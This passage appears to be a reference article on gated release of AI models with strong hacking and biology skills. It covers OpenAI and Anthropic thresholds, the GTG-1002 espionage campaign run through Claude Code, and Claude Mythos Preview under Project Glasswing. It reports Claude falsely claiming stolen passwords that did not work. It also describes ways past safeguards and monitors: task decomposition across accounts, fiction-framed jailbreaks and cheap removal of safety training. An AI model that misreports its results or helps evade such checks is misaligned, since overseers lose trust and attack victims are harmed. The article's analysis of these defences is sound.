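# Gated release of AI models with dangerous cyber and biological capabilities

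## What gated release is and how a public version is made weaker

Gated release means releasing an AI model so that only vetted users, or nobody outside the developer, can use its most dangerous capabilities. The models are large general-purpose systems that write text and code and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2026 several developers, including the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have released their most capable models in two versions. The public one blocks or reroutes dangerous requests about hacking and biology, while vetted customers get one with fewer restrictions.

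Developers do this because the dangerous skill and the useful skill are mostly the same. To repair a program, a security engineer has to find its flaws and often has to prove that they matter by writing an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to attack a system. An attacker takes the same steps but leaves out the repair. Both prize zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to those who could fix them. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously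 unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed patches, but an attacker who ran the same search would now have several hundred zero-days.

Virus research can also be used to protect people or to harm them. A vaccine researcher needs to know what lets a virus spread between people or escape an immune response, and so does a person who wants to make a virus worse. Anthropic, whose Claude models help biologists structure data and automate the design of experiments, calls AI "fundamentally a dual-use technology". A software company can often ship a patch quickly, so a flaw that defenders find first loses much of its value to attackers. But nobody can protect a population from a virus that quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, warns that a novel agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions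 while society has few safeguards against it. The case for sharing capability widely with defenders is therefore stronger in cyber than in virology.

A developer needs to sort requests in both fields, because refusing them all would deny defenders a valuable tool and answering them all would give that tool to attackers. Sorting them one by one is hard because the text of a request rarely reveals why the user wants the answer. Most of the subject's terms describe this sorting and the ways it fails.

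| Term | Meaning | Example from cyber | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | The help a model gives a malicious user beyond what other available tools would give | Someone who cannot program obtains a working attack on a mail server | A model diagnoses the failed step in a novice's attempt to grow a dangerous virus |
| Dual-use request | A request that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose | A user who may or may not own a website asks for a list of its flaws | A user asks which mutations help a flu virus infect mammals |
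| False positive | A harmless request that a safeguard blocks | A student's homework question about a flaw that the vendor patched years ago | A nurse's question about anthrax vaccination |
| False negative | A harmful request that a safeguard lets through | A thief's request for password-stealing code passes as a request for a testing tool | A poisoner's question passes as one about food safety |
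| Safety margin | The band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through | Blocking all exploit-writing, even for users who say that they own the target | Blocking most questions about virus engineering, though scientists ask many of them |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards | An attacker splits an intrusion into innocent-looking programming tasks | A user presents a weapons question as dialogue for a novel |
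| Universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, not one narrow case | One template that works for any exploit | One template that works for any pathogen |
| Red-teaming | Testing safeguards by having experts try to defeat them | Security researchers try to extract a forbidden exploit | Virologists try to extract a forbidden protocol |

When developers adjust a safeguard to miss fewer harmful requests (false negatives), it blocks more harmless ones (false positives). In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A safeguard that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests. If the developer lowers the threshold for blocking so that the safeguard catches 99, and the error rate on harmless requests rises to 5%, it will block about 50,000. The larger safety margin stops four more harmful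 requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm those four requests could have done.

### Five ways to weaken the public version

The main method in the 2026 releases leaves the model unchanged and adds a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and stops the main model from responding when it detects possible misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for such classifiers to score an answer while the model was still producing it, so that the system could stop a dangerous answer partway through. When the classifier blocks a response, the user sees a refusal or the system passes the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Because the main model keeps its full capability, it can answer a dangerous request that the classifier misses as well as a vetted user's model could.

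In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that its refusals can cover a broader range of dual-use requests when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. A model with one set of weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, can therefore help one user and decline the same request from another, so the skill must have survived the training. Experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, also suggest this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. So small a budget could hardly have taught the model new expertise, so the model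 must already have had the knowledge that it was trained to withhold.

Removing knowledge or skill from the weights is more ambitious. A developer can filter documents on, say, pathogen engineering out of the training data, or can train a finished model until it does badly on questions about the subject, which researchers call unlearning. If this works, the public model lacks the capability, so a jailbreak has little to unlock. But removal may be only partial, a user can paste a missing paper into the conversation, and further training can restore the knowledge. The method arguably suits biology better than cyber, because dangerous virology is concentrated in a specialised literature that a developer can filter out, whereas finding software flaws draws on the general programming skill that customers pay for. Removal also affects every user, so a developer that wants to offer the capability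 to vetted virologists has to maintain a second model.

A developer can also withhold tools or features. The public product might have no web browser, no place to run code, or no option of working unattended for hours. The model keeps its knowledge but loses the means to act on it by itself. This can matter a good deal, since OpenAI qualifies its own account of what Astra can do in cyber with the condition "with the right tools and access." Chat users have only the tools the developer supplies, but programmers who use an API, an interface for calling the model from their own software, can run its commands on their own machines and rebuild much of what the developer left out. Custom training carries a particular risk, because users may be able to remove the model's protections with it. Toh and Jain also cite Zhan and colleagues, who did this to a closed model through its developer's own training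 service.

Trusted access programmes give vetted people or organisations a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 plans already included one, in which the company would judge a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use before relaxing any safeguards. If the developer withholds a model from the public entirely, the public system has none of its capability, and the remaining danger comes from thieves, insiders and badly chosen partners. If the public may use the model with safeguards on, the public system has the capability and only the unfiltered form is restricted. Either way, the developer has to host the model. A host can monitor use, revoke accounts and update safeguards, but Toh and Jain point out that it can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

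### The same model behind filters

The public version is often the same model as the restricted one with filters in front, not a smaller model or one trained on less data. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one such pair. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among its standard protections. Exempting a user from a filter makes sense only if the underlying model can do what the filter blocks.

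The safety of such a public version depends on its filters. Anyone who gets past them has access to the strong model's full capabilities. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, which is one reason Anthropic pairs its classifiers with security controls against theft. An advantage of the design is that the developer can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model.

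Because any one filter can fail, developers stack several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Suppose that refusal training and a classifier each let through one harmful request in ten. Together they let through one in a hundred if their failures are independent. That independence is doubtful for jailbreaks, because a disguise good enough to fool the model may also fool the classifier. In that case, the second layer adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

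### The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Developers gate only some models. Each developer's safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each field it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended systems that society relies on, without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general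 goal.

The line between OpenAI's High and Critical levels is blurry. In December 2025 OpenAI said High includes models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", which sounds like a good part of Critical. A Critical model can do this across many systems and at every severity level, without a person guiding the work. The levels differ more clearly in what they require of OpenAI. High requires it to have safeguards ready before it releases a model outside the company. At Critical the duty begins during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI restated the Critical one on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and eleven days later it announced in *Pacing model development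 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. These are usually called CB-1 and CB-2, after the numbering of threat models in Anthropic's risk reports. CB-1 covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

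CB-2 covers systems that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A model meets Anthropic's test if a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use it to design and deploy an agent from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". By a small number, Anthropic means something like hundreds. The test concerns harm at least on the scale of COVID-19.

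This CB-2 wording took effect on 26 May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of company policies, the earlier text concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. The new test appears harder to meet, because replacing a world-leading specialist takes more capability than helping a team. Findings of "not crossed" from before and after the change therefore rest on different tests.

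Anthropic also distinguishes what it promises from what it thinks is necessary. At CB-1, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include classifiers, vetted exemptions and red-teaming. At CB-2, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. For the whole industry, it recommends a stricter standard at CB-2, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard unilaterally.

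OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's help to attackers relative to a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's biological High threshold, which concerns novices who create known threats, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the uplift a model provides today depends on what else is available now, and it shrinks whenever a rival or an open-weight model catches up. So a model can be well over a threshold and still offer an attacker little that is new.

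### Precedents, 2019 to July 2025

OpenAI made a well-known early attempt at controlled release with GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by later standards. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was staged release, which limited access mostly by delaying it. The early public versions had fewer parameters and were less capable. Once the full model was out, anyone could download it, and OpenAI no longer had any control over it.

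Developers began applying dangerous-capability thresholds to model releases in 2025. In May Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons in internal tests. Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. It also wrote that it was difficult to identify precisely how strong the safeguards had to be, because the possibility of AI helping individuals to obtain and use such weapons was "not yet empirically established". In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and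 operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, record that multiple companies added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

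## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

The safeguards that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 did not cover hacking. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, labels the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

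The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported 30 breaches in its opening line, but Anthropic never claimed that many.

A human operator chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved between machines inside the network and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. Anthropic estimates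 that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and according to its web summary, people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary first said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it a day later.) Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

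The 80 to 90% figure covers running the attacks but not preparing for them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software framework that passed tasks to Claude and managed the results, and that people had built it. He thought the intrusions would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. By his account, Claude greatly increased the output of skilled operators. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to mount similar attacks, but GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that because it was well resourced and professionally run.

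Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the group's sustained activity. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This cut the campaign short, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It did not publish the date of the first intrusion, so outsiders cannot work out how long the group had been active.

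### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Investigators who report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can then search their own systems for these traces (Murray, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, 2025). Anthropic published none, so a company could not find out whether the same group had attacked it. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that the outlet asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic with Volexity, a security firm that had published indicators a month earlier with its report on a suspected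 China-linked group using language models.

Other critics doubted that the AI had made much difference. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reported that independent researchers had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open-weight models, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source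 models.

The attribution to China also puzzled some observers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a state group with access to private models would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught. She suggested the group wanted to be seen. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and to targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

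Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He also agreed that the operation was not fully automatic. Private sharing helps the organisations that receive the data, but no one else can use it to verify the account. The estimate of 80 to 90% is still based on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

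Later cases have weakened the argument that agents cannot do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, though it lacks overall figures on the scale of misuse. Microsoft had described the method used in one of the cases, a Russian espionage operation that attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, two months before the report. That supports Anthropic's reporting in general but does not confirm the figures for GTG-1002.

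### Why judging one request at a time is not enough

Anthropic wrote that each task in the GTG-1002 campaign "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security testers also routinely check which services a server exposes or whether a password still works. A classifier given only one such request must therefore either allow both attackers and testers or block both.

A harmful plan can be split into requests whose answers are all permitted, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to give a prohibited answer. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. A classifier could therefore judge every request correctly and still miss the plan.

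The problem also occurs outside hacking. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do. In April 2026, Anthropic found a larger case, in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

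The 2025 benchmark paper argues for stateful monitoring, which uses earlier requests to assess new ones. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of six steps is five times as common among attackers as among other users. An account that takes one step has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging to an attacker, which is far too low to justify a ban. If the steps are independent, the chance rises to about 60% for an account that takes all six. But if the attacker spreads the steps evenly over three accounts, each account shows only two, and its chance is about 1 in 400.

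In practice, an honest tester who takes one step usually takes the others too, so the steps are not independent. Even a monitor that sees the complete history may therefore need outside evidence, such as proof that the tester has a contract with the target.

The activity of a whole account shows things that a single request cannot, such as simultaneous work on several targets or a pace that no person could sustain. Counting the techniques an account used is less useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and matched the account's activity to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 scored 100 and had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more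 than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had linked its techniques into an operation that ran largely by itself. Anthropic is now developing detection signals for that kind of multi-step work. Since the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, it cannot show how many similar operations went unnoticed.

Researchers have also tested stateful monitors, which compare activity across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), an attacking system divided difficult hacking tasks among several accounts, and standard monitors struggled to detect the misuse. The stateful monitor caught it 30% earlier in the attack and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. It also helped against jailbreaks during a two-month red-teaming exercise, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak across accounts.

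A flag that comes thirty percent earlier may still come too late. In one of the criminal cases Anthropic described in 2026, the intruders went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a divided plan typically does lesser harms, such as taking passwords, several steps before it completes the main one. A monitor that notices them can stop the rest of the plan, but the agent already has the passwords. The benchmark gives credit for a flag on any step, including one the agent goes on to refuse. A good score therefore shows that the monitor raised an alarm, which is easier than preventing the harm.

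### What one provider cannot see

Each provider sees only the work that users send to its own models. The dating-app studio used Claude for its conversations, a small model from another company to suggest replies to its gig workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers, but only after an investigation.

Attackers can also choose models with weaker safeguards. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher using Claude to help study how dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic counts this as a success because it limited the uplift. It also reports finding no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in investigations up to August 2026. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also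 have used other models or escaped detection.

False and stolen identities make it hard to know which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* compares a group of users who secretly pool their answers with independent users who happen to send the same requests. If the provider sees identical traffic in both cases, a monitor that relies only on this traffic can't tell the groups apart, so it has to flag both or neither. According to the paper, earlier studies got their positive results when the monitor had access to the history across which the attackers shared answers.

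Stolen and fake identities are already in wide use. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to call a model. The requests appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it suspects abuse, which should make fake accounts harder to maintain but does much less to stop someone using a real customer's stolen key.

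Some of an attacker's work never reaches the AI provider. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' own framework tracked each attack, decided when to move to the next phase and combined the results. Claude received separate tasks without the wider malicious context, so Anthropic's investigators had to reconstruct the plan from them. Most of the group's other tools were open-source programs that anyone can run without an AI provider. Anthropic can search past requests only if it has kept them, and the developer of a downloadable model has no requests to search when attackers run the model on their own machines.

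## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld from the public

Anthropic stopped the GTG-1002 campaign only after the group had broken into some of its targets. When the company later trained Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better at hacking, it decided not to give the public access. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

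Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel biological or chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It withheld the model largely because of the model's cyber skills. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and join those into a complete attack. This skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it.

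Anthropic could have released a public version behind classifiers, but it wrote in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Glasswing partners get very little filtering. Classifiers detect exploit development, ordinary searches for flaws, and prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, but Anthropic blocks none of these, so that defenders can work freely. It therefore relies on choosing partners well and monitoring what they do.

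### What the tests found

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. The researchers ran many copies at once and gave each a different file so they would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

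*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed, though the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also built a Linux exploit from flaws that developers had already fixed, in under a day and for less than $2,000. The exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had a working one by morning.

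Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in a test on the Firefox browser. It turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because the researchers left out some defences, including the sandbox, which confines an intruder who has taken over a page. Nearly all the successes also used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since patched. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models without those two flaws.

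Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from a file) for some of the findings it was withholding. It can use these later to prove that it had the files in April, but a hash doesn't show whether the file describes a real flaw.

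The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. The main one simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance.

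The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also gave the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. At a well-run company, staff might notice an intruder that set off alarms and shut it out long before step 32. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In another outside test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

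### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own systems and on open-source software, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

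On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), bringing the total to roughly 200. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October, Anthropic began moving the members into its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

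### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with over five times its usual number of patches. All three companies control their own code and employ engineers to repair it. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

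Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have moved much more slowly. Anthropic scans these projects itself and keeps a public count of the flaws it reports to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November. The later count includes flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

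| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. By November the Claude models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

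In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses those patches. Many were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those flaws would still have been open in November, over five months later. That estimate is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and some of those may not describe real flaws.

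A patch also protects only the people who install it. Mythos Preview can build an exploit from a published fix, so attackers with a similar model can use each patch to break into machines that have not yet been updated. Anthropic therefore advises software makers to ship fixes faster and users to install them sooner.

### Unauthorised users from the first day

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of outsiders had started using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. According to The Next Web, the group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people gather information about unreleased AI models. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones, and they proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that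 one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The guess also drew on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access.

Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. On 22 April it told the news site PYMNTS that it had no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

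A contractor's access and a good guess were enough for the group to reach the model without stealing its weights or finding a jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers detect misuse rather than unauthorized users, so they may have had nothing to flag if the group's requests were harmless. But Anthropic's main safeguard for this model was restricting who could use it, and that restriction apparently failed for two weeks. A criminal group with the same access could have used that time to collect exploits.

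### Whether withholding was worth it

The main argument for withholding the model is that defenders needed time. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a general release of Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. He contrasts this with OpenAI's vaguer fears about GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Glasswing was meant to get the most important systems repaired before that could happen.

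That argument depends partly on how much the model adds to what attackers already have. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws whose disclosure period has ended, which partly answers him. But its own researchers concede that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws.

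The head start was probably short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By then GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step attack. That is only one test, but it suggests that Anthropic's lead lasted weeks rather than years. Companies like Mozilla could make good use of even a few weeks, but open-source maintainers would need almost four years to clear November's backlog at 23 patches a week, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. More people to check reports and write fixes would help maintainers more than a longer delay.

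Withholding the model also let one company, Anthropic, decide who counts as a defender and set the conditions for access, though it has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to the model through their cloud services. The expansion in June added partners in other countries. But Anthropic has said that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so a bank or power company outside those countries has little reason to expect access.

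Smaller organisations were also at a disadvantage, because Anthropic favoured those whose failure would affect enormous numbers of people. A regional hospital or a town's water company would rarely qualify. They mostly run software that others write, so they benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, provided they install the update. This doesn't help with software they wrote themselves. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members. Admitting more would help more organisations but would also add accounts and contractors through which the model could leak.

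Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's most capable model for general research and programming, but its terms barred even the partners from using it for such work. Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class to everyone once it could reliably block their most dangerous outputs.

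## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

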